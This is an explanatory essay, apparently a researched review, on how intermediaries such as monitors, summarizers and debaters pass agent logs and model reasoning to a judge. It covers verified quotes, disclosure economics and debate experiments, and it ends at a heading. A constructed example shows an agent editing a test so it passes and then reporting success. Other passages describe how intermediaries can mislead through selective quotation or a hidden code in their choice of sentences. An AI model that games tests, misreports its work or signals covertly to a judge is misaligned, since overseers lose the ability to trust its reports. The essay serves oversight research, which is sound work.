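# Extractive and generative intermediaries in AI oversight

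## Records, intermediaries and judges

People who oversee AI systems often have to make decisions about material they have not read. An AI agent may spend hours repairing a program and leave a log as long as several novels, and someone then has to decide whether it did what its user wanted. A second model can read the log and pass on something shorter. In this arrangement, the *record* is the full material under review, such as a document, a model's written reasoning or an agent's log. The *intermediary* is the second model, and the *judge* is the person or model that decides from what the intermediary passes on.

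An *extractive* intermediary may only select or quote parts of the record word for word, while a *generative* intermediary paraphrases or summarizes the record in its own words. The distinction comes from research on automatic summarization. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) describes extractive methods as taking sentences from the source and "abstractive" methods as generating new text. In a *mixed design*, the intermediary writes its own claims but must link them to quotes or locations in the record.

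### Three settings

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called *debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Some questions come with more material than a human can take in, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. For these, the debaters may reveal small parts of the material as they argue, which makes each debater an intermediary with a stake in the verdict. Some evidence has to be shown, because two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody reveals the coin. According to the paper, debate works only if the revealed material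 "cannot be a lie".

The second setting is the monitoring of a model's *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes to itself while reasoning, before it acts or answers. A *monitor* is a model that reads another model's reasoning or actions to find problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads the chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. A monitor is a judge if it makes the decision itself and an intermediary if it passes its findings to a person. Korbak and colleagues stress that a chain of thought is an incomplete picture of the reasoning behind an answer. Even an exact quotation from it can therefore leave out part of that reasoning.

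Agent logs are the third setting. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, in a loop to pursue a goal. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines logs as any records generated by the use of an AI system: the user's messages, the model's responses and reasoning, its calls to tools, what the tools returned, and details such as timestamps and error codes. Reviewers search logs for the causes of failure. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions that they also look for cases where a model misreports its progress or omits something important.

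An agent can cause problems without any misconduct. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete entries from a dataset and so changes the population that the analysis represents. The choice may be sensible, but the user would still want to know about it, and the evidence is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

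### Why the judge does not read everything

The most obvious reason to use an intermediary is the length of the logs. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which describes a tool for studying the logs of coding agents, reports that raw logs from 3,973 runs averaged 35,664 lines and about three million characters. For one agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, the average was over ten million characters. Agents often repeat the same searches and checks, but a reviewer cannot know which parts of a log are repetition without looking. Dubois and colleagues give an example in which each attempt at a task could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a single evaluation of 400 attempts could use up to a billion. They recommend reading a sample by hand and scanning the rest automatically.

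*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that trading agents act continuously and that human reviewers cannot read every decision.

A model can take the judge's place and read much faster, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic ran into this limit when it began to monitor how customers used its Claude models to operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) explains that a single interaction could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a model could review only one at a time. Some misuse can't be detected that way. A request to click a button might come from somebody testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and only the pattern across many requests distinguishes the two. Summarizing each interaction in a few hundred tokens let the monitor compare hundreds of them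 together.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) identifies the tokens a monitor reads and writes as its main expense, at prices that vary roughly tenfold between model tiers. The cost also depends on how often the monitor rereads the log. For a log of *n* messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once, as it arrives, reads *n* messages. A monitor that starts again from the beginning each time a message arrives reads 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For a log of 100 messages the totals are 100 and 5,050, and for 1,000 messages they are 1,000 and 500,500. Rereading gives the monitor the context of every step, but its expense makes it the first option a budget rules out.

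Privacy would be a reason to use an intermediary even if reading took no effort. Sumers and colleagues note that having people read conversations that no automatic filter has flagged raises privacy concerns. An intermediary can limit what a person sees, but a summary of a private conversation may still reveal private information, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the originals. Dubois and colleagues suggest removing personal information while preparing logs for analysis. This is prudent, but it means the "full" record may already be incomplete before any intermediary reads it.

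The intermediary makes the job feasible, but the judge now depends on it. The judge needs the intermediary because the judge cannot read the record, and so cannot easily tell whether the intermediary did its work well. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* states the difficulty in auditing terms: a model that audits another model produces one more "management representation", an assertion that somebody must take on trust, unless its conclusions rest on records.

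### Four degrees of freedom

Designers can limit this dependence by limiting what the intermediary may write. The strictest rule allows it only to select passages. The summarization systems that Zhang, Wan and Bansal examined, for example, pick out sentences or parts of sentences and string them together in their original order. One of the simplest takes the first three sentences of an article. Irving and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which a debater may reveal one pixel of an image. An intermediary that can only select still has considerable power, since it chooses what to show and where each extract begins and ends.

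A looser rule lets the intermediary quote and comment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters argued about a short story that the judge could not read. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations from the story, which were highlighted for the judge. The rest was the debater's own argument. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so a round with two debaters could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar arrangement with AI debaters. The debaters were instructed to support their points with quotations, but the software checked only the text they had marked as quotations. This is the loosest kind of mixed design, because the rule covers only the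 quotations and the commentary around them can assert anything.

In the third arrangement, the intermediary writes claims and attaches a *source locator* to each, a pointer such as a line number or event identifier to the part of the record that supports the claim. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on Claude, returns each supported claim with the supporting passage and its location, given as a range of characters in plain text, pages in a PDF, or blocks in material the developer has divided up. For trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes a reviewing model that cites the identifiers of the records supporting each finding, while ordinary software keeps the records and a human signs off. *LEDGER* (2026) uses such links to let a reviewer trace something the agent reported back to the action that produced it, the file that holds the evidence, and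 any check that validated it.

A locator may not lead all the way back to the original record. Transluce's *Docent Agent* investigates collections of agent runs in several steps and writes a report citing the runs behind each claim. According to its documentation, each step can cite only the items passed directly into it. If one step summarizes fifty runs and the next step reads only that summary, the second step can cite the summary but not the runs.

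The fourth degree is free summary. In Anthropic's system, the model first condenses each interaction into a structured account of what the user wanted and what resulted, and a second pass summarizes those accounts into a report on the user's overall activity. The model chooses every word at both stages. Sumers and colleagues also had the second pass cite representative interactions so that a human reviewer could look at them, which brings the system closer to a mixed design. Pure examples of any of the four degrees are fairly uncommon in practice.

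### How an intermediary can fail

*Fabrication* means passing on something that the record does not contain. A generative intermediary can do this in any sentence. Limiting an intermediary to extracts prevents fabrication only if something enforces the limit, because a language model instructed to copy may still alter a quotation or invent one.

*Omission* means leaving out something in the record that the judge needed. Every intermediary is meant to leave out nearly everything, so leaving something out counts as omission only if the judge needed it. What a judge needs depends on the question. If an agent deleted a backup file, for example, a judge reviewing the agent's safety needs to know, but one reviewing its spelling does not.

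*Misleading selection* means passing on true extracts that together give a false impression. Zhang, Wan and Bansal give an example from a news article about a team that planned to clear rubbish from Mount Everest. The article also mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb the mountain. An extractive system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". Both fragments come straight from the article, but a reader will conclude that the climbers died collecting litter. Selecting complete, accurate sentences from only one side of a story is a subtler way to mislead than splicing, because nothing looks wrong.

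### What a verified quote proves

A *verified quote* is a quotation that software has matched character for character against the record. In the system of Khan and colleagues, a debater puts its quotation between two tags. The software strips the punctuation from the quotation and the story, turns both into lower case, and searches the story for the quotation. It then relabels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. No model takes part in the matching, so the debater's eloquence can't affect the result.

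Most of the design choices concern how closely a quotation must match its source. Requiring an exact match would reject accurate quotations over differences in spacing or the shape of quotation marks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) ignores these differences, then requires one unbroken span of at least two words and eight characters. Code discards quotations that fail, along with any assertion left without a valid quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts both unbroken quotations and those with an ellipsis in the middle. Each relaxation makes it easier for a misleading quotation to pass. With punctuation stripped, "No, tests failed" and "No tests failed" are the same string. A rule that allowed any ellipsis would accept "the repair did … work" as a quotation of "the repair did not work".

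Other systems prevent misquotation while the model is writing. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering model that writes a claim, then the title of a document, then a quotation. During the quotation, the software lets the model produce only text that occurs in the document.

Either route shows the judge that the words are in the record, but not whether they support the claim beside them or whether they are true. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which describes a system for collecting facts about plants and animals, states that its string match proves neither that the words support the claim nor that the claim is true. Menick and colleagues likewise warn that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false, and that a model can pick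 misleading evidence from a respectable source. String matching cannot close these gaps, because they concern meaning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a second model to check whether the quotations support the claim, and it sees only the user's question, the claim and its quotations. It can detect that a quotation falls short of the claim, but not what the next paragraph of the source would have added.

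A quotation can be genuine and its content false. This risk is greatest with agent logs, because much of a log consists of the agent's own statements about its work.

### A constructed example

In a constructed example, a program adds up the price of an order. For one sample order the right total is 12, but the program returns 15, so a test that expects 12 fails. A user asks an agent to repair the program. The agent leaves the program as it is and changes the expected value in the test from 12 to 15. It then reruns the tests and ends with the sentence "All tests now pass". The agent's log is thousands of lines long, and the judge sees only what an intermediary passes on.

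| Design | What the judge receives | What the judge will probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | "All tests now pass" | The agent repaired the program |
| Extractive | The changed line of the test, before and after: expected value 12, then 15 | The agent altered the test |
| Generative | "The agent found the bug and fixed it." | The agent repaired the program |
| Generative | "The agent changed the test's expected value from 12 to 15 so that it would pass. It did not repair the program." | The agent altered the test |

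The closing sentence would pass any string match. It is also true, since the tests do pass, and it misleads only because the intermediary left out why they pass. If the agent had written "I fixed the bug", that false sentence would have passed the same check. The false summary is a fabrication, because the log contains no repair, but a reader couldn't tell this from its wording, which is as smooth as the good summary's.

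The changed line is the best evidence in the log, but the judge needs context to interpret it. Tests are sometimes wrong, so a judge who does not know that 12 was the right total could mistake the edit for an honest correction. It would also help the judge to know that the agent never edited the program itself. An extractive intermediary has trouble conveying this because the log has no line to quote for something that did not happen. The good summary states it in six words, but the judge has to take them on trust.

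A mixed design, in which the intermediary writes claims and cites the record to support them, can help a judge catch a misleading claim but doesn't guarantee it. For example, an intermediary could write "The agent fixed the bug" and cite the record's closing sentence, which reports that the tests pass. The locator and quotation would be accurate, but the judge would still have to notice that passing tests don't show that the program was repaired, and then look for the edit. In a debate, the other side could quote the changed line in reply, if it had found it.

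## What theory predicts about selected evidence and free statements

An intermediary that selects quotations can mislead a judge by leaving things out, and one that writes freely can also make things up. Economists have studied both problems since around 1980, usually with a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two traditions, one in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie, and another in which the informed party can say anything and lie without penalty. They make nearly opposite predictions about how much the buyer learns.

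### A seller who cannot forge

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The seller knows the number and has a certificate that proves it. The seller may show the certificate or stay silent, but cannot forge one. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, so they pay 7 for a proven 7. The seller wants the highest price.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 5.5. Every seller with a 6 or higher would then do better by showing the certificate. Once they all do, buyers can work out that a silent seller has a 5 at best, and the price of a silent seller's product drops to 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 then want to show their certificates too.

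| Round | Qualities still silent | Price paid to a silent seller | Qualities that now show proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | none |

Only the seller with a 1 has no reason to disclose it, and by then buyers can infer the 1 from silence as reliably as from a certificate. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Buyers end up knowing every seller's quality, although no law requires disclosure and half the sellers would have been better off if everyone had stayed silent.

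The rounds only make the logic easier to follow. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that rational buyers can reach the same conclusion in one step, without any experience of the seller. His example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can't put a false label on the box but can put a vague one. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller may as well give the exact number. This holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitors to pressure them into disclosing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport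 them.

Both results need strong assumptions. In Grossman's model, anyone can check the seller's claim for free after the sale. A claim about the number of apples in a box meets that standard, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not, since nobody could say what would refute it. Milgrom's buyer must be able to notice that information is missing, which is a harder condition to meet. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but an exact quotation can't show that nothing was left out.

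### A seller who can say anything

Without certificates, sellers can describe their products however they like. If the words "this is a 9" fetched a higher price than any others, every seller would use them, including the seller with a 1, because anyone can say them. Buyers couldn't tell which sellers really had a 9, so they would learn nothing from the claim and would pay 5.5. The same reasoning applies to any other statement that fetched a premium, so every statement sellers make must bring the same price. Economists call these free statements *cheap talk*.

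The buyer learns nothing from the seller's claims because the seller wants a higher price whatever the truth is. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a better-informed sender's interests only partly conflict with the receiver's, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a product's quality can be any number from 0 to 10, and a broker who advises buyers wants the price to land as close as possible to one unit above the true quality. If buyers believed exact figures, the broker would add one to every figure, so buyers can't trust exact figures. But the broker can honestly grade products as "low" (below 3) or "high" (above 3). Buyers will pay the average of each range, 1.5 for low and 6.5 for high. When the quality is exactly 3, the broker would like a price of 4, which is 2.5 away from both prices. Below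 3 the broker prefers the low price and above 3 the high one, so it gains nothing by lying.

With this bias, honest advice can support at most two grades. Halving the bias allows three, and a bias of 2.5 or more allows only one, so the buyer learns nothing. More generally, Crawford and Sobel proved that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar, if they coordinate on the most informative outcome.

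In practice, lying often has drawbacks for the liar, such as a risk of getting caught. Kartik's paper models a case between the two traditions, in which the sender's penalty grows with the size of the lie. Senders then exaggerate, but their claims still carry some information. A generative intermediary may be in this position if somebody occasionally checks its summaries against the record and the penalties are large enough to affect how it writes.

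### When the proof may not exist

Unraveling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a certificate to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has such information, so silence may not mean that the manager is hiding something.

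In the seller example, suppose that half of all sellers, chosen by luck, have no certificate. Picture 20 sellers, two for each quality, of whom one has a certificate and the other doesn't. The ten without certificates have to stay silent, and their qualities add up to 55. Suppose also that sellers with certificates hide them if their quality is *t* or lower. That adds *t* silent sellers, whose qualities add up to 1 + 2 + … + *t* = *t*(*t* + 1)/2. The average quality of a silent seller, and so the price, is

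(55 + *t*(*t* + 1)/2) / (10 + *t*).

For *t* = 4 this gives a price of 65/14, or about 4.64. Sellers who could prove a 4 or less do better by hiding the certificate, and those who could prove a 5 or more do better by showing it, so no seller wants to switch. No other cutoff is stable. With *t* = 3 the price would be about 4.69, and the seller with a 4 would want to hide the certificate as well. With *t* = 5 the price would be about 4.67, and the seller with a 5 would rather show it.

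So the unraveling starts as before but stops at 4. The sellers of bad products hide among the sellers who have no proof, and part of the cost falls on a seller with an excellent product and no certificate, who gets 4.6 for a product of quality 10. How much stays hidden depends on how common certificates are. If nine sellers in ten had one, only qualities 1 and 2 would stay hidden, at a price of about 2.9.

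A judge who relies on an extractive intermediary to read an agent's log is in much the same position as these buyers. If the intermediary passes on nothing about deleted files, the agent may not have deleted any, or the intermediary may have left the deletion out.

### When there is room for only part of the evidence

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data, even though the salesman can prove all of them. In the outcome he describes, the salesman always reports the *k* most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a product has ten customer ratings and the salesman shows a 9, another 9 and an 8. The buyer should infer that the other seven are 8 or lower. A buyer who reasons this way won't be systematically fooled, but can't tell whether those seven ratings are all 8s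 or all 1s.

The buyer can do better by setting rules for what counts as persuasive. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) analyzes a listener who must choose between two sides on the basis of five independent facts, each of which favors one side or the other. The listener wants to pick the side that most of the facts favor but has time for only two arguments. If one speaker presents both arguments and any two are enough to win, the speaker wins wrongly in 10 of the 32 possible combinations of facts, those in which exactly two facts favor the speaker's side.

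A small change to the rule reduces the mistakes to four. The listener sorts the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts a pair of facts only if both come from the same group. A speaker with three favorable facts always has two in one group, so the listener never rejects a deserving case. A speaker with exactly two favorable facts wins only if both are in the same group, which is true of four combinations. The listener is therefore right to find some pairs more convincing than others, even though all five facts carry equal weight.

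Adding an opponent can reduce mistakes if the second side speaks after hearing the first. The best rule then leads to three mistakes, compared with four for a single speaker and five when the two sides present one argument each at the same time. Under the best rule for speaking in turn, whether a reply succeeds depends on which argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge replies this way, and asked 58 students how to answer an expert report that one television channel was better on Tuesday. The students could cite an equally good report in favor of the other channel for Wednesday or for Thursday, and about 69% chose Wednesday. Choosing Thursday looks like an admission that the first channel was also better on Wednesday. A judge can therefore learn something from the choice of an extract that its words don't state.

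Glazer and Rubinstein briefly mention a procedure that makes no mistakes. The first debater names three facts as favoring their side, and the second wins only by proving that one of them doesn't. A debater who has three favorable facts can name them safely, but one who has fewer must include a false claim, which the opponent can disprove. The procedure needs at most one piece of proof. Rules that allow only two arguments, each a proven fact in the speaker's own favor, lead to at least three mistakes. The procedure avoids these mistakes because it lets the first debater make claims without proof. This result is encouraging for mixed designs, in which the intermediary makes claims that somebody can check, but the procedure requires an opponent who knows all the facts.

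Checking can also work without an opponent. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), an employer wants to hire an applicant only if their average performance in two earlier jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one previous employer. Suppose each performance is a random number between 0 and 1, and the applicant deserves the job if the two add up to at least 1. Without input from the applicant, the employer's best rule is to check one job and require at least 1/2, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the applicant chooses which job to check and the employer requires at least 2/3, the error rate falls to a sixth, the lowest any rule can achieve.

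The employer in this example gains by letting an interested party choose the evidence, as long as the employer raises the standard to compensate. In other cases it is better to check at random. Suppose there are three yes-or-no facts and a request is justified if at least two are true. The listener can ask the speaker to name two true facts and then check one of them at random. A speaker with only one true fact escapes detection half the time. The overall error rate is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness. In AI oversight, the equivalent would be a judge opening a random citation from an intermediary's report.

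### What a rival adds

A seller's rivals have an interest in showing buyers what the seller hides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when such competition brings out the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize one of its conditions as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. If the parties' interests are opposed enough, the buyer doesn't have to be a clever skeptic, because someone else will supply the evidence the seller left out.

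Suppose the market where half the sellers have no certificate also has a rival who wants the price low and can show a copy of any certificate that exists. The seller will show good certificates and the rival will show bad ones. Silence then means that there is no certificate, so buyers again pay a silent seller 5.5. Sellers can no longer hide a certificate that shows a 1, and sellers who have no certificate are no longer paid less because others hide bad ones.

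However, the rival must be able to find the evidence and be willing to present it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosure is costly, adding senders can leave the receiver worse off, because each sender discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more. Debate between language models gives the debaters opposing interests by design, but experiments are needed to show whether they find the evidence.

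### Messages hidden in a selection

So far the receiver has either taken the evidence at face value or reasoned about what was missing. If the judge is a model too, the intermediary and the judge may also develop a shared code.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, studied systems in which one model selects words from a text and a second model predicts a label from those words alone. The selected words are meant to explain the prediction, but developers train the two models together to predict accurately, which doesn't require the words to be evidence for the label. For example, the selector could classify a beer review itself, then pass on a comma if the review is favorable and a period if it isn't. The second model would learn this code and predict perfectly, but the punctuation mark would explain nothing to a person reading it. To prevent this,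 Yu and colleagues add a third model that tries to predict the label from the words left behind. Training penalizes the selector when the third model succeeds, which pushes the selector to include the real evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call selections with such hidden content "Trojan explanations". They also point out that people who see highlighted text tend to assume the decision was based on it, when the selector may have decided first and then picked text to match.

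The capacity of such a code is easy to calculate. An intermediary that picks 5 sentences out of 200 and keeps them in their original order has

(200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,535,650,040

possible selections. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 31.2, so the choice alone can carry up to 31 bits, whatever the sentences are about. For comparison, suppose that five sentences contain about 600 characters, and that ordinary English carries about one bit per character, which is close to Claude Shannon's estimates from 1951. Free text of the same length could then carry about 600 bits, roughly 19 times as much.

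Restricting an intermediary to extracts therefore narrows the channel considerably. The 31 bits are an upper limit, because most selections would look absurd. If only ten of the sentences were plausibly relevant, there would be 252 possible selections, or about 8 bits. But a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" takes only one bit, so no realistic limit on extracts would stop an intermediary from signaling its verdict to a judge that knows the code.

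### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Letting an adversary use a code is one way to break it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) takes its characters from a type of proof system in computer science. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a small part of each input and may answer "don't know". Merlin selects parts that help Arthur reach the right answer, while Morgana selects parts of the same inputs to lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them made the selection.

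The comma code fails under these conditions because an unfavorable review usually contains a comma, which Morgana can pass to Arthur to get the wrong label. To avoid this, Arthur has to rely on parts that rarely appear in the other class.

The guarantee uses two measurable error rates. The *completeness error* is how often Arthur fails to give the right answer when shown Merlin's selections. The *soundness error* is how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class; answering "don't know" does not count as an error. If both rates are low, then under certain conditions the parts Merlin selects must carry real information about the class.

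As a simple case, suppose half of all logs show misconduct, and Merlin always points to the same phrase in those logs. If the completeness error is 5%, the phrase must appear in at least 95% of the misconduct logs. If the soundness error is 5%, it can appear in at most 5% of the innocent logs, because Morgana could point to it wherever it appears. Of all the logs that contain the phrase, at least 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05), or 95%, show misconduct. The phrase is therefore evidence of misconduct, even if nobody understands how Merlin or Arthur works internally.

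The guarantee can fail when there are many phrases. Suppose 100 misconduct logs each contain a different phrase, and one of 100 innocent logs contains all 100 phrases. Merlin can point to the right phrase in every misconduct log, while Morgana can fool Arthur with only one innocent log, so the soundness error is 1%. But each phrase occurs in exactly one misconduct log and one innocent log, so finding it doesn't help Arthur tell which kind of log he has. Wäldchen and colleagues call this pattern *asymmetric feature correlation*, and their guarantee weakens as the correlation increases.

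The guarantee also depends on how capable Morgana is compared with Merlin. She doesn't have to be perfect, but if she can't find misleading parts that exist, the measured soundness error will be too low. The experiments used small datasets for which the researchers could calculate the information directly. Agent logs would be a much harder test, partly because measuring either error requires inputs with known correct labels.

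### How well the assumptions fit a model intermediary

The assumption that evidence can't be forged is the easiest to satisfy, because software can check quotations against the record. But this check only catches forgery by the intermediary, and the record may still contain false statements by the agent. An agent's own remark that it fixed a bug is closer to a free statement than to verifiable evidence. The output of a test program is better evidence if the agent couldn't tamper with the test.

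Judges usually don't know what a log contains, so they can't assume that missing evidence is bad news. Designers can change this for particular questions. If the software always records which files an agent changed, the judge can demand that list and treat its absence as bad news. This is like giving more sellers certificates, and it helps most with questions someone anticipated.

The seller's motive fits AI oversight less well. Buyers can be skeptical in the right direction because they know that sellers want high prices. A judge may not know what an intermediary wants, or whether it wants anything. Many of its failures are probably mistakes, whereas these models assume that the informed party knows the truth. An extractive intermediary that overlooks an altered test isn't hiding it, and one that fails to find proof of good conduct may have searched badly. A judge who always assumed the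 worst would blame agents for their intermediary's mistakes.

Theory doesn't favor extraction in every case. If an intermediary is competent and shares the judge's aims, the judge can trust its free statements, and restricting it to quotations only makes it harder to explain context or report that something never happened. Extraction is worth more when their interests conflict. But to tell which case applies, the judge would already need to know a good deal about the intermediary.

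A code hidden in the selector's choice of sentences works only if the judge can read it. A human who has never trained with the selector would see only a slightly odd selection. The risk is greater when developers train the intermediary and a model judge together and reward them for agreeing, and it may also arise when both are copies of the same model.

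## Experiments with judges who cannot read the source

The theoretical case for rivals who expose each other's omissions assumes that they will find the missing evidence and that the judge will reason well about it. Researchers have tested both assumptions by showing intermediaries a whole picture or story, hiding it from the judge, and counting how often the judge picks the right answer to a question about it. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024, and the language models in them are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The comparisons between designs are more likely to remain valid, because most of them used the same models and questions throughout.

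### Revealing single pixels

The strictest extractive design comes from the paper by Irving and colleagues that proposed debate. It used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a whole image, and each named a digit, one truthfully and the other falsely. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge, an image classifier, had four or six. They could not alter pixels or add comments. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

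Irving and colleagues first trained the classifier on randomly chosen pixels. They then counted a success only if the honest debater beat an opponent arguing for each of the nine wrong digits, which makes the result comparable with the classifier's ordinary task of choosing among ten digits.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
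| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the last column, the dishonest debater named no digit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy by 37 points when the dishonest debater had to commit to a digit, but by only 11.5 points when it didn't. Much of the benefit therefore came from tying the evidence to a claim that the dishonest debater couldn't change later, which is a point in favor of mixed designs.

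Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that debaters could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit. This kept an honest debater from refuting "8" by showing a dark pixel where an 8 needs a stroke. In the example of the altered test, an extractive intermediary had the same trouble showing that the agent never edited the program.

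The debaters in this experiment were search programs that tested thousands of continuations on the judge before each move. The result shows what selected evidence can do when both sides know the judge and play almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that language models can play that well with text.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the debaters argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. If one debater falsely claims that a certain spot is green, the other can reveal that pixel and win, and a debater who declines to do so has in effect conceded the claim. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult. As in Glazer and Rubinstein's procedure, the debaters need very little proof, mainly because they can threaten to provide it. Irving and colleagues left formal tests to future work.

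### Choosing sentences

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, applied the same idea to text. Their agents could only pick sentences from a passage. Each agent was assigned an answer and tried to pick the sentences that most raised a question-answering model's confidence in it. The questions came from English exams for students in China, and teachers had written the wrong answers to look plausible.

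In one test, people saw a single sentence that an agent had picked to support one of four answers. When that answer was right, they chose it 74.6% of the time, compared with 52.5% when they saw no sentence. When it was wrong, they chose it 31.1% of the time, compared with 15.8% when they saw no sentence. Right answers were easier to support, but a genuine sentence still nearly doubled how often people chose a wrong one. Because the agents could not fabricate anything, the test measures the effect of misleading selection directly.

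Model judges could be even easier to mislead. For one short dialogue with three possible answers, the agents found a sentence for each answer that made the judge model more than 99% confident in that answer.

In another test, agents for each possible answer competed by picking sentences from a passage, and people read only the sentences the agents had picked. They saw an average of 3.3 sentences from passages averaging 18.2. They answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.3% for people who had the full passage and 52.5% for people who had none of it. Competition added little to this result. Readers did just as well (73.5%) with sentences that other people had picked without supporting any particular answer, and nearly as well (69.7%) with the sentences that a simple program rated most similar to the question. Competition matters more when the judge can't assume that the selector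 is neutral.

Extracts can also help a judge that can read the whole source but does poorly on long texts. Perez and colleagues trained a model on short passages and tested it on long ones. It scored 44.1% when it read the long passages in full and 50.2% when it read only what competing agents had picked. It scored 44.7% when it read randomly chosen sentences, so shortening the text was not enough by itself.

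### Extracts with arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, found no sign that explaining what extracts mean helps judges more than the extracts alone. They hired freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Each writer supplied an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three extracts. Judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, and could look at the story but didn't have time to read it properly.

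The researchers selected the incorrect answer options in several ways and reported judges' accuracy separately for each. Judges who had only the story were right in 62.5% to 70.2% of cases. Extracts raised accuracy to between 72.3% and 74.0%, but adding arguments to the extracts didn't improve it further, with accuracy between 67.7% and 71.7%.

In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading. Judges who said they read the extracts were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no difference. But each additional extract made judges 2.8 points more likely to choose the answer it supported, even without any arguments, so judges may be swayed by the number of extracts as well as their content.

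One explanation for the null result was that judges saw no rebuttal of either argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this by having a second group of writers reply to the original arguments. They also selected 16 judges for accuracy and gave them up to five minutes. Under the first of two payment schemes, judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the replies as well. None of these differences was statistically significant.

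The judges in both studies could search the story themselves, so they needed an intermediary less than someone who must rely on one entirely. The studies are therefore weak evidence against debate, but better evidence that people who have good extracts don't gain much from an advocate's commentary.

### Debates between people

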